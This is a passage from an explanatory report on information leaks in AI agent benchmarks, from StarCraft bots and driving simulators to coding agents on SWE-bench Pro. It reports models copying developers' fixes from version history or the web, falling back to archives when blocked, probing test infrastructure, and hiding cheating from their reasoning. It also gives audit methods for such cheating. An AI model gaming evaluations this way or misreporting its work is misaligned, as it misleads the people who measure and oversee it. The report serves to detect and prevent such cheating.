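The contest changed in other ways between the two years. The number of tasks doubled to 100, and the number of houses grew from three to seven. The organizers also shortened the default time limit from 2 times to 1.5 times the average human time. But teams could choose their own robot, and the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) supplied 20,000 human demonstrations, twice as many as before. Teams could also draw on another year of progress in AI, including the language model behind the coding agent that Larchenko and colleagues used.

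The rise therefore shows only that any harm from removing segmentation was smaller than the combined effect of everything that improved. The change may not have harmed some teams at all. Qu and colleagues, for example, had used colour images without segmentation in their main experiments in 2025, so a ban would have removed an input their agent did not need.

All 50 tasks from 2025 returned in 2026, so researchers could make a closer comparison by running a leading agent from each year on those tasks with the same robot and time limit. They could then train a second copy of each agent with segmentation. Comparing the two original agents would measure general progress, and comparing each agent with its copy would measure the value of the segmentation labels.

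## Information that leaks through permitted channels

Information that an agent is not allowed to receive directly, such as the output of a removed sensor, can still reach it through a unit's number, an object's name, a route or a folder of files. Agents made heavy use of such a channel in some documented cases, while in others someone noticed that an agent could use one but there is no record that any agent did.

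### Fog of war in StarCraft

In StarCraft, two players build bases and armies while a "fog of war" hides whatever their own units cannot see. Scouting takes time and units, so finding out what the enemy is doing is part of the contest. Bots play an old version of the game, Brood War, through BWAPI, a free programming interface that by default reveals only the visible part of the game. Its complete-map flag lifts the fog. While the flag is off, a bot can access only visible units, according to the bwapi-lua documentation. Tournament software can lock such settings, and the 2025 *Tournament Rules* for the yearly contest at AIIDE, an academic conference, require bots to disable the flag.

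AIST (2018), another tournament for StarCraft bots, banned the flag and several ways of inferring what the fog hides. Bots could not base decisions on the game's random seed, track player ID numbers, or exploit enemy unit ID numbers.

A program computes its apparently random choices from a number called a random seed, so a bot that knows the seed and the procedure can reproduce those choices. AIST's rules list the opponent's starting location and race as facts that a bot might infer this way. On a map with four starting locations, the opponent could be at any of three, and a scout that checks them in turn has to visit two on average to find the opponent. A bot that used the seed could skip the search. According to the rules, players' numbers could also reveal the starting location, presumably because the game assigned numbers and locations in a related order.

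Unit numbers can reveal how much the enemy has built. Suppose the software numbers both players' units in a single sequence, in order of creation. A bot that has created 10 units and then meets a new enemy unit numbered 16 can infer that the enemy has created about 6. A very low enemy count early in the game suggests a "4 pool", in which a player stops at four workers and attacks almost immediately. AIST's rules give the 4 pool as an example of what a bot could detect.

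The organizers evidently considered the unit-number leak real, since they cite an entry in BWAPI's public list of known problems. But the rules do not mention any bot that exploited unit numbers, the seed, or player numbers. AIIDE's 2025 rules forbid cheating in general and have no clause on seeds or identifiers.

AIST's bans restrict how a bot uses a unit's number, because the bot still receives it. Enforcing them means reading code, so AIST required entrants to submit their source and prohibited deliberate obfuscation. A reviewer can spot a line that compares a unit's number with a threshold. But a neural network that takes unit numbers as input could learn from its games to make the same inference without any such line in its code, and its developer might never notice.

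### Units that keep their identity

Bot developers have disagreed about whether using this kind of information is cheating. In *Questions*, a thread on BWAPI's discussion group, SimonC (2011) pointed out that an enemy unit kept the same reference in the software when it entered the fog and came out again. The interface withheld much about the unit while it was hidden, but when it reappeared a bot could identify it as the same unit, while a person who sees one soldier leave and a similar one arrive has to guess.

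SimonC's example was a hydralisk, a unit that can turn into a different unit called a lurker. A bot that sees a hydralisk and later a lurker with the same reference can infer that the enemy has one fewer hydralisk, while a person might count both. The bot also can't be fooled by an enemy that repeatedly shows the same few units to make its army look larger. SimonC called this an "exploit" and asked how others felt about using it in a tournament. The developer Krasimir Krystev recommended it because writing a bot with decent tactics was hard enough even with the extra information. The thread does not establish which bots used it.

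A persistent identifier can also leak a unit's location. Jools (2013) reported such a fault in Spring, another strategy game engine. A player orders a sniper to attack the enemy commander, and the enemy then makes the commander invisible under cover of a radar jammer. The sniper keeps its order and still receives the commander's updated position. Jools gives steps to reproduce the fault but does not mention anyone using it in a competition.

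Hidden information reached a working StarCraft bot in at least one case. *visible enemy vespene*, a post by the developer of the bot Steamhammer, describes a fault involving vespene gas, which players collect from geysers to pay for advanced units. Human players can see how much gas remains in an uncovered geyser or one under their own refinery, but not in one under an enemy refinery. BWAPI reported the amount in all three cases. If a geyser started with 5,000 units of gas and 4,000 remain, the enemy has collected 1,000, which limits what it could have bought.

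Steamhammer used these amounts only to choose sites for new bases. The leak made little practical difference because by the time the bot took over a destroyed enemy base, the refinery was usually gone too and the gas was legitimately visible. The developer planned to use gas amounts for strategy, where the leak would have had a large effect, and so reported the fault and considered making the bot ignore the data. According to a comment on the post, BWAPI's maintainers have since committed a fix.

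### Object names that contain coordinates

AI2-THOR, the household simulator behind ALFRED, gives every object an identifier made from its type and position. The example in AI2-THOR's documentation is `AlarmClock|-02.08|+00.94|-03.62`, where the three numbers are coordinates in metres. An agent that receives this identifier can read the clock's position from it to the nearest centimetre, even if the benchmark withholds the object's "position" variable.

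The coordinates in the identifier can go out of date. A maintainer explained in 2022, in a post republished on Lightrun's *meaning of `ObjectID` attribute*, that the simulator creates the identifier when it loads the scene and does not change it when an agent picks the object up or puts it down. The identifier therefore leaks the object's starting position. For many household tasks, that is what an agent most needs, because the object it has to find, such as a mug in a cupboard, has not moved since the episode began.

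An agent can use the coordinates in object names without knowing its own position. If the name of a table in view contains the coordinates (1.00, 0.90, 2.00) and the name of the missing mug contains (3.00, 0.90, 2.00), the mug is two metres from the table. AI2-THOR also uses these names to label its object masks and its lists of what each container holds, and it returns one when a program looks up which object is at a given point in the image. A developer could remove every variable called "position" and still pass coordinates to the agent with the masks.

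The maintainer was answering someone who had found these identifiers in ALFRED's task descriptions. ALFRED's rules forbid the use of simulator metadata in the test scenes, so an agent that read coordinates from an identifier there would break the rules. Neither the documentation nor the maintainer's answer describes an agent that did so.

### Driving by the route

An agent can also extract more from a permitted input than the organizers expected. In CARLA, the driving agent receives each route as a series of satellite coordinates called target points, about 30 metres apart on average. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) asked in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* why agents trained by imitation completed long routes when small steering errors should have accumulated and carried them off the road. The target points come from a detailed map and lie in the centre of the lane, so even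 an agent without a map regularly receives the lane centre's precise position, which it can use to correct its steering.

To test this explanation, they trained one version of a driving agent with target points and another with plain commands such as "turn right". They trained each version three times and tested each trained agent three times. The version with target points completed 84 percent of the route on average, compared with 56 percent for the version with commands. It never strayed far from its route, while the other did so 0.86 times per kilometre. The overall driving score, which also penalizes infractions, was 39 with target points and 32 with commands, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs.

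Jaeger and colleagues also forced cars out of their lanes to see how the agents would recover. The planned paths bent towards the nearest target point, which brought a car back to the lane centre if the point was close. If the point lay beyond a bend, the agent cut the corner and could end up in the opposing lane. A network design that preserved more spatial detail from the sensors reduced this problem and raised route completion to 93 percent with the target points still provided.

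The shortcut probably led developers to credit the wrong parts of their systems. Another agent's developers reported that a component that refines the planned path of their agent, LAV, raised route completion by 50 points. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the target points, which only that component received. Target points were still in use in 2025, when Nguyen and colleagues fed them directly into the part of their student network that produces the path.

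### Planning from the car's own motion

Cameras made little difference in a popular driving test based on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. In this "open-loop" test, a planner predicts the car's path over the next three seconds without controlling the car, and is scored against what the human driver did. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that received the car's past path and motion but no camera or laser data. Its average error was about 20 percent lower than that of planners that used perception.

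In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment without the past path, which they considered a possible leak because a human driver had produced it. Their network, Ego-MLP, received only a driving command and the car's speed, acceleration and turning. They compared it with two well-known camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed.

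| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, without motion data | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, with motion data | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, without motion data | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, with motion data | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

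Ego-MLP matched the best camera-based planners on the usual measures, error and collisions. When Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blanks, it could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths hardly got worse. The paths became absurd when they changed its speed reading to 100 metres per second.

They attribute the result mainly to the data, since 73.9 percent of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. The recorded motion probably also reflects what the human driver saw. If the driver has begun to brake for a pedestrian, a planner can predict further braking from the car's deceleration, without the picture. The brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example reveals the driver's decision in the same way. A planner that controlled the car would lose this hint, because the car's motion would then result from the planner's own earlier decisions.

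The last column of the table shows a measure that Li and colleagues added, the share of predicted paths that cross the edge of the road. Ego-MLP did worse than UniAD on it, so the cameras contributed something the usual measures missed. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation*, a 2024 paper on a different planner, agrees that motion data makes it easy to score well on the original measures but denies that open-loop testing is meaningless. It attributes the problem to the choice of test data and measures, and values open-loop testing for its speed. The road-edge results support that view, since a better measure exposed Ego-MLP's weakness in an open-loop test.

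### Why these shortcuts break no rule

Target points and motion data are part of CARLA's standard observation, since the organizers give every entrant the route and permit a speedometer. An agent that uses them still belongs to $\Pi_h$, the set of policies in the earlier inequality that act only on permitted observations. The Habitat agents that exploited wall-sliding, which was a feature of the simulator's physics, also belonged to $\Pi_h$.

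These scores compare entrants fairly, but they show less than they seem to. An agent that completes its route by aiming at target points has shown that it can drive when given accurate lane positions. It may not be able to find the lane with a camera. Because the rules allow agents to use target points, a designer who wants to test that ability has to change the input or the test rather than penalize entrants.

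AIST's organizers instead left the bots' inputs unchanged and forbade an inference from unit numbers, which also arrive through the official interface. Without that rule, a bot that reasoned from the numbers would be taking a shortcut much like the driving agents'.

### Exploring the building beforehand

Permitted observations can also leak information if an agent gathers them before the attempt that counts. In Google's RxR contest, an agent follows written directions through a building. Suppose it tries several routes, compares what it saw along each with the directions, and submits the best one. Every picture would come from the ordinary camera, but the agent would choose its final path after seeing where each route led.

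On the RxR entry form, teams state whether their agent explored the test environments and whether it trained in them. Google's *User FAQ* counts beam search, a method that pursues several candidate routes at once, as exploration. Such entries are allowed. The waiting time between official attempts applies separately to each combination of answers, so a team can submit one entry with beam search and another without it on the same day.

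The single-attempt rule of the related RxR-Habitat contest forbids such exploration. But according to Google, entrants run their own agents, upload the coordinates and tick a box to confirm the required sensor settings. Like ALFRED's action files, the coordinates cannot show how the agent chose its path.

Researchers in this field treat advance exploration as a separate condition. *Scaling Data Generation in Vision and Language Navigation* (2023) reports 80 percent success on an earlier set of directions and states that the agent neither explored in advance nor used beam search. Without that statement, a reader could not tell whether the agent had already searched the building.

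### Fixes left in the repository

Tests of programming agents provide the best evidence that agents have exploited leaks on a large scale. SWE-bench and its successors use real bugs from public software projects. The agent receives the project as it was before the developers fixed the bug and has to write its own fix, which hidden tests then check. The developers' fix is the privileged information. The agent needs to read the project's files, which often include a version history that records every change. If the benchmark's makers copy the whole history, it also contains later changes, including the developers' fix.

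Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe how the AI company Poolside noticed the problem. Over one weekend of training, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20 percent to about 64 percent, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way. The model had learned to search the history for the later repair and copy it. After Poolside removed the later history, agents looked for the project on the code-sharing site GitHub. When GitHub was blocked, they tried web archives and package registries. Not all of these attempts succeeded.

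Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks it used let agents find solutions through leaked history or web searches. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same fault in SWE-bench's official files, and an experiment in which another model, Qwen3-32B, learned during training to look up later changes. Both reports say that the developers repaired the files before their own evaluations.

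An agent can also learn from other traces that an answer exists. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a task based on a 2019 fault in the program jq. The test computer had a newer version of jq, so the agent could not reproduce the fault. It concluded that someone had already fixed the problem, so it started searching for the fix.

### How much the leaks raised scores

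Jain, who works for the coding company Cursor, used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as retrieving the known fix. Of all attempts, 57 percent found it on the public web and 9 percent in the version history. Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

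The score fell much less than the amount of copying might suggest. If the audited attempts are the ones behind the 87.1 percent score, about 400 of some 637 successes used a retrieved repair, but the restricted score was only about 103 tasks lower. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the copied tasks by itself. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found a similar pattern in a model that solved 351 tasks by copying reference solutions from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, so about a third of those successes depended on the leak.

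Some of the change between two runs is due to chance, and restricting internet access also removes legitimate help such as documentation. Dan and colleagues cite a parallel study in which 186 of one model's passes became failures after researchers blocked the leaks, while only 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would produce a much more even split.

The leaks also changed the order of models in Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark.

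| Model | Open environment | Restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5 ranked above GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in the open environment but below both in the restricted one. Opus 4.6 performed almost as well in the restricted environment as in the open one.

### Differences between models

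Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the record showed that the agent had deliberately used a bypass, or misrepresented its work, and that this affected its grade or was meant to. For SWE-Bench Pro, they calculated each model's violation rate over the tasks it passed, so the number of tasks differs between models.

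| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Violations rose steeply as models became more capable, then fell in the newest ones. The models did not all have the same access to the history and the internet, so the table cannot show how much of either change came from the models themselves. Part of the fall is also statistical, because a model that stops copying may fail the task, which then drops out of the comparison. This effect explains only a small part of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, since Fable 5's rate was still 67 percent on the 36 tasks both models passed.

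The rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 13 percent. Luo and colleagues therefore do not treat the rates as fixed properties of the models.

It is also not always clear whether looking up an answer breaks the rules. Adams and colleagues describe an agent on another Terminal-Bench task that had to reconstruct a graphics program. The agent found a similar published program and took inspiration from it without copying it directly. Programmers do this all the time, and an agent whose instructions allow web searches might reasonably do the same.

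A task description can also leak the solution. Dan and colleagues audited SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks and found 22 whose instructions gave away details of the solution or the hidden tests. One set of instructions identified the block of code to change. An agent that follows such an instruction has done nothing wrong, but the task no longer tests whether it can find the fault. Such leaks are also easy to over-diagnose, since the engineers who checked the audit's warnings rejected 26 of those about solution leakage.

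The newest models can score highly without these leaks. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks, deleted the later history and blocked all internet access except the connection to the model. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4 percent of the remaining 642 tasks. When they left the internet open, the model downloaded the project's repository in only 25 of 642 attempts.

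## How to audit what an evaluated agent can observe

A score supports a claim about an agent's ability only if we know what information the agent received. An SPL of 0.8 is good evidence that a robot can navigate by camera if the camera was its only source of information, but a robot with a much weaker vision system could get the same score if it also received its exact position. An audit checks which information reached the agent and whether that information changed the score.

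An audit is worth doing even when nobody has tried to cheat. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what evaluators want to measure and how the test works in practice. The *Background* part of the same write-up explains that what counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. If an agent reads a leaked answer in good faith, its score is still misleading, and a rival that ignores the leak still ranks lower than it should.

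Readers can rarely check an agent's inputs. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while four on older benchmarks with fixed questions averaged 0.66. None of the eight fully identified the software environment the agents ran in. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the averages are rough.

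An audit can follow nine steps, and every one of them misses some leaks.

| Step | Leaks it catches | Leaks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every channel | Diagnostics, file names, error messages | Channels that nobody thinks of |
| 2. Compare the list with the stated observation | Extra fields with plain names | Forbidden facts inside permitted fields |
| 3. Run agent and simulator in separate processes | Direct calls to the simulator | Anything the evaluator itself sends |
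| 4. Pass only listed fields | New or forgotten fields | Data hidden inside a listed field |
| 5. Replace a suspect channel and rescore | Dependence on that channel, however it encodes the facts | Small effects, and channels left untested |
| 6. Run a baseline without the legitimate input | Unknown routes to a high score | Leaks that the baseline cannot exploit |
| 7. Log every message to the agent | Differences between the rules and the actual run | Information that arrives by another route |
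| 8. Inspect code and transcripts | Deliberate lookups | Use that leaves no visible trace |
| 9. Publish the input list with the score | Mistakes that outsiders can recognize | False or incomplete lists |

### Listing the channels

The auditor can begin by printing everything the agent receives at the start of an episode and after one action, including nested fields and the "info" dictionary. The auditor also lists the task description, the files the agent can open, its network access and any error messages. For each item, the auditor records where the value comes from, because names can be misleading. In BEHAVIOR, for instance, the "joint positions" of the robot's base are its location on the map.

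A direct way to find disguised information is to change a fact that the agent should not know and see whether its inputs change. Suppose a mug is in one of two closed cupboards. The auditor starts the simulator twice, with everything identical except the mug's cupboard, and compares the observations. If $s$ and $s'$ are the two states, the agent's inputs should satisfy

$$o(s) = o(s')$$

An auditor can compare the agent's starting observations in two runs that differ only in which closed cupboard holds a mug. Random sensor noise has to be the same in both runs, so that any difference reveals something about the mug's location. A list of AI2-THOR's object identifiers would fail immediately, because the mug's identifier contains its coordinates. The auditor can then repeat the same actions in both runs, and the observations should stay identical until a cupboard opens. The comparison needs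 no statistics, but it covers only the facts that the auditor thought to change.

Checklists help auditors remember which channels to inspect. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from 17 benchmarks and earlier reports of faults. It covers whether a task requires the intended ability, whether the grading recognizes success, and whether the developers report results properly. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found task problems in seven, grading problems in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten.

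One item on the checklist requires developers to isolate the agent from the ground truth. SWE-Lancer, a test of programming agents, failed it. The developers had put the tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100 percent without solving any tasks. SWE-bench Verified passed the same item, with a note that the agent could not access the ground truth. CAISI reports that users later discovered agents could find fixes in the version history of the project they were supposed to read. The assessors had considered the host computer's files but overlooked this history.

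### Separating the agent from the simulator

If an agent's code runs in the same process as the simulator, it may be able to call the simulator's functions or read its memory. BEHAVIOR avoids this by running the agent as a policy server that exchanges messages with the evaluator. The agent's container should also have no access to the simulator's files or network ports, since the agent could use either to bypass the message channel.

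This separation is hard to add later. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. After a coding agent repaired the benchmarks, the original exploits mostly stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. The repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks.

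Those four already had features such as strong isolation, and after three rounds of repair fewer than 10 percent of their tasks remained exploitable. Where the agent and the evaluator shared a process, BenchJack could usually get around the repairs. Many of the flaws concern grading rather than observation, but separating the agent from the evaluator protects both. Wang and colleagues published a 30-question checklist for developers to use before release.

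The evaluator should then copy only the fields on a fixed list of permitted fields into each message. Deleting forbidden fields instead fails when a software update adds a field that nobody has forbidden yet. ViZDoom, for example, gained orientation and velocity variables that the Doom contest's written rules never mentioned. The evaluator should also check the format of each field. If the rules allow a colour image with three values per pixel, the evaluator should remove any fourth value, because it could hold hidden coordinates.

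The same reasoning applies to internet access. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes blocking five GitHub addresses and warns that the fixes may be incomplete. For Cursor's tests, Jain used a stricter rule that blocked all connections except those to approved package registries. This rule would stop an agent that looks for a web archive after losing access to GitHub, as Poolside's agents did, whereas a short list of blocked sites would not.

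### Replacing a suspect channel

Sometimes the auditor can't tell from the code whether a channel matters. For example, the object numbers in an agent's input might be arbitrary labels, or they might reveal which objects the task requires. To test this, the auditor can replace the channel's values with random noise, as in the Doom contests, or with values from a different episode, and then rescore the agent. Values from a different episode look normal but don't match the current world.

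An agent that ignores the channel should score equally well in each case. A drop in score shows that the agent depends on the channel, but it tends to overstate how much the information helps, because the agent has not been retrained without it.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 124 of 200 episodes with the suspect channel live and in 118 of 200 with noise. The success rates are 62 and 59 percent, a difference of 3 points. If the two sets of episodes are independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

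$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200} + \frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −7 to +13 points. The result is compatible with a channel that does nothing and with one that adds 10 points to the score, so the test cannot tell. An auditor who reported "no significant effect" and cleared the agent would be making a mistake.

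For a difference of 3 points to equal 1.96 standard errors, the number of episodes in each condition would have to be

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(0.62 \times 0.38 + 0.59 \times 0.41)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}000$$

With this many episodes, an audit will still miss a true effect of exactly 3 points about half the time, because the measured difference will fall below the 3-point threshold. An auditor who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect needs about 4,200 episodes per condition.

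Using the same starting conditions for both versions can greatly reduce these numbers. Much of the variation in scores comes from some episodes being harder than others, and an episode with a distant goal is hard in both conditions. Let $b$ be the number of starting conditions in which the agent succeeds only with the live channel, and $c$ the number in which it succeeds only with noise. The difference in success rate is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

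$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that in the example $b$ is 16 and $c$ is 10, so the agent gets the same result both times in the other 174 cases. The standard error falls to 2.5 points. The 3-point difference is still inconclusive, but with the same rate of disagreement it would reach 1.96 standard errors at about 550 starting conditions instead of 2,000.

The saving depends on how often the paired results agree. If they were unrelated, about 48 percent of the pairs would disagree and the auditor would gain nothing from pairing. Results will be closer to unrelated when the agent makes many random choices, as language models often do. If the agent and the simulator are both deterministic, the auditor may not need whole episodes. They can feed the agent the same recorded observations with only the suspect channel changed, and any change in its actions shows that it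 uses the channel.

Large effects are much easier to detect. Jain's restricted test lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro by 14.1 points over 731 tasks, which is almost seven standard errors even if the two runs are treated as independent. For Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 1 point. But Jain removed the version history and restricted the internet at the same time, so these figures do not separate the effects of the two channels. The size of the effect also depended on the prompt, and attempts to find the answer became more common when the instructions told the model to work without stopping.

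### Taking away the legitimate input

An auditor can also look for unknown leaks by running an agent without an input it is supposed to need. A navigation agent given black images instead of camera images should do badly. If it does well, either another input reveals where to go or the task is too easy. Ego-MLP, the driving network without cameras, exposed a weakness of this kind in nuScenes. The auditor should train a new agent without the camera images, because an agent that learned to rely on them may fail even when another input contains the answer.

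The simplest baseline is an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues tried one on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed. An agent passed these tasks if it left the database alone, so the do-nothing agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The fault was in the grading, but the baseline would have revealed a leaked answer just as well. Zhu and colleagues also report that τ-bench, SWE-Lancer, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and BIRD had no published results for a trivial agent and no published measure of statistical significance.

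Evaluators can also make a task impossible to solve honestly. According to CAISI, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic did this with common programming benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. In a simulator, evaluators could use the two doors from the earlier example but remove any way to look behind them. An honest agent would be right half the time and would rarely score above 57 percent over 200 episodes, so a higher score would suggest a leak.

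A baseline tested without images can miss a leak. For example, a simple network may be unable to read coordinates in an object's name, while a language model could do so immediately. A high score without images doesn't prove there is a leak either, since the agent may have learned that mugs are usually in cupboards.

### Keeping a log

The best place to record the agent's inputs is immediately before they leave the evaluator, after all the wrappers have run. A log taken earlier would miss anything a wrapper adds. Complete logs can be large. A ten-minute Doom match at 35 frames per second produces almost 5 gigabytes of uncompressed colour images at the default resolution. If the simulator is deterministic, the evaluator can instead store the starting conditions, the actions and a short digital fingerprint of each message. An auditor can then replay the match and check that the fingerprints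 agree.

Logs can also be wrong. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two well-maintained leaderboards, HAL and tau2-bench, from their published files. Some records listed actions that the grading program had written as if the agent had taken them. In another case, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialized one by 13 points because the grader had scored only about half of the general-purpose agent's episodes and stored the rest as failures. Grading the missing episodes closed the gap. Liu recommends labelling the origin of every recorded action and reporting the share of episodes that the grader scored. An auditor can test an input log by sending a known marker through each channel and checking that it appears in the log.

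### Reading transcripts

For agents based on language models, the evaluator can keep a transcript of the messages, commands and results. CAISI describes the system it used to search its old transcripts in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Three language models read each transcript along with a list of known forms of cheating, examples of what did and did not count, the agent's score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

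On Cybench, where agents solve hacking puzzles to find a secret string, agents succeeded by using answers found online in 0.3 percent of the logs. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded by using newer versions of the code in 0.1 percent. The highest rate, 4.8 percent on CVE-Bench, came from agents fooling the grader rather than finding hidden information. Hamin and Edelman present these figures as lower bounds. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file.

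Later audits found more cheating. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) grouped similar transcripts so that an AI auditor could compare them, and found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4 percent. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts individually. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, and removing them lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 to 26.1 percent.

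CAISI calculated its percentage from all logs, including failures, while the other two audits counted only successes. Kouremetis's figure would be about 15 percent of all logs, still about 50 times CAISI's. The audits also covered different models, and CAISI found that only o3 and GPT-5, the newer and more capable models in its sample, had succeeded by looking up Cybench answers. The figures therefore do not show how much of the increase came from the models and how much from closer review.

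Stein and colleagues also found a leak that came from an entrant, so a log of the benchmark's own messages would not have shown it. The top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ran the model inside a program that gave it a file of notes, which contained the exact answers to two tasks. Stein and colleagues replaced the results of every run that mentioned the file with those of the next-best entry using the same model. This lowered the entry's score from 81.8 to 71.7 percent and its rank from first to fourteenth. The corrected score is an estimate, because some of the replaced runs may have been legitimate.

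Agents do not always leave such clear evidence. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked and often left it out of their written reasoning, so reviewers have to read the commands as well as the explanations. A neural network that controls a robot may leave no record except its movements, so auditors of simulator benchmarks have to rely more on inspecting code and replacing channels.

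### False alarms

Automated reviewers also flag honest transcripts, and when cheating is rare, most of their flags can be wrong. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, the rate CAISI found on Cybench. A reviewer that catches 95 percent of cheating and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest transcripts would flag about 28 transcripts with cheating and 500 honest ones, so only about one flag in 18 would be correct.

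Harbor's *rewardhackbench* lets developers measure such error rates on 1,000 labelled transcripts, of which only 154 are clean. A much larger share of the same reviewer's alarms would be correct there, about 99 percent, because most of the transcripts contain cheating. Developers need to adjust for the high share of cheating before they apply the results to ordinary logs.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a reviewer that flags too much and narrowing its criteria after people have read what it flagged. CAISI's reviewers improved markedly once they had the intended solution, since a hacking puzzle can hide its secret in many places and an honest solution may look suspicious. Jain's auditor, by contrast, did not know whether each run had passed, so the result could not influence its judgement. CAISI had tried withholding the result,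 but its reviewers struggled to tell from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded.

Clearer rules also reduced false alarms. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any further information about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. It rewrote the instructions to allow source code downloads and forbid published attacks. But written rules do not replace isolation. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions lowered the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

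### What an audit costs

Human review is expensive. jonathanpgabor reports in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task received an average of three hours of it, or almost 270 hours for all 89 tasks. Even so, *Benchmarks as Software*, a 2026 case study, found defects in 28 of those tasks using automated checks and language-model reviewers. Repairing the tasks raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents. An audit may still be worth the money to an organizer who cares only about the ranking, because closing the leaks in Jain's study changed the order of the models.

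Organizers can shift some of the work to entrants. Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript of every successful attempt, scores attempts that exploit a loophole as zero, and removes entries whose developers cheated. Free software also helps. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes Inspect Scout, an open-source review tool from UK AISI and Meridian Labs, and a joint paper on how to build and validate such tools.

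For a simulator benchmark, the measures that require the least work are listing the channels, filtering the fields and running a trivial baseline. A small team can do all three before the contest opens. Running thousands of extra episodes makes sense mainly for a channel that is still in doubt after inspection, or for an entry that is about to win.

### Does isolation make a test unrealistic?

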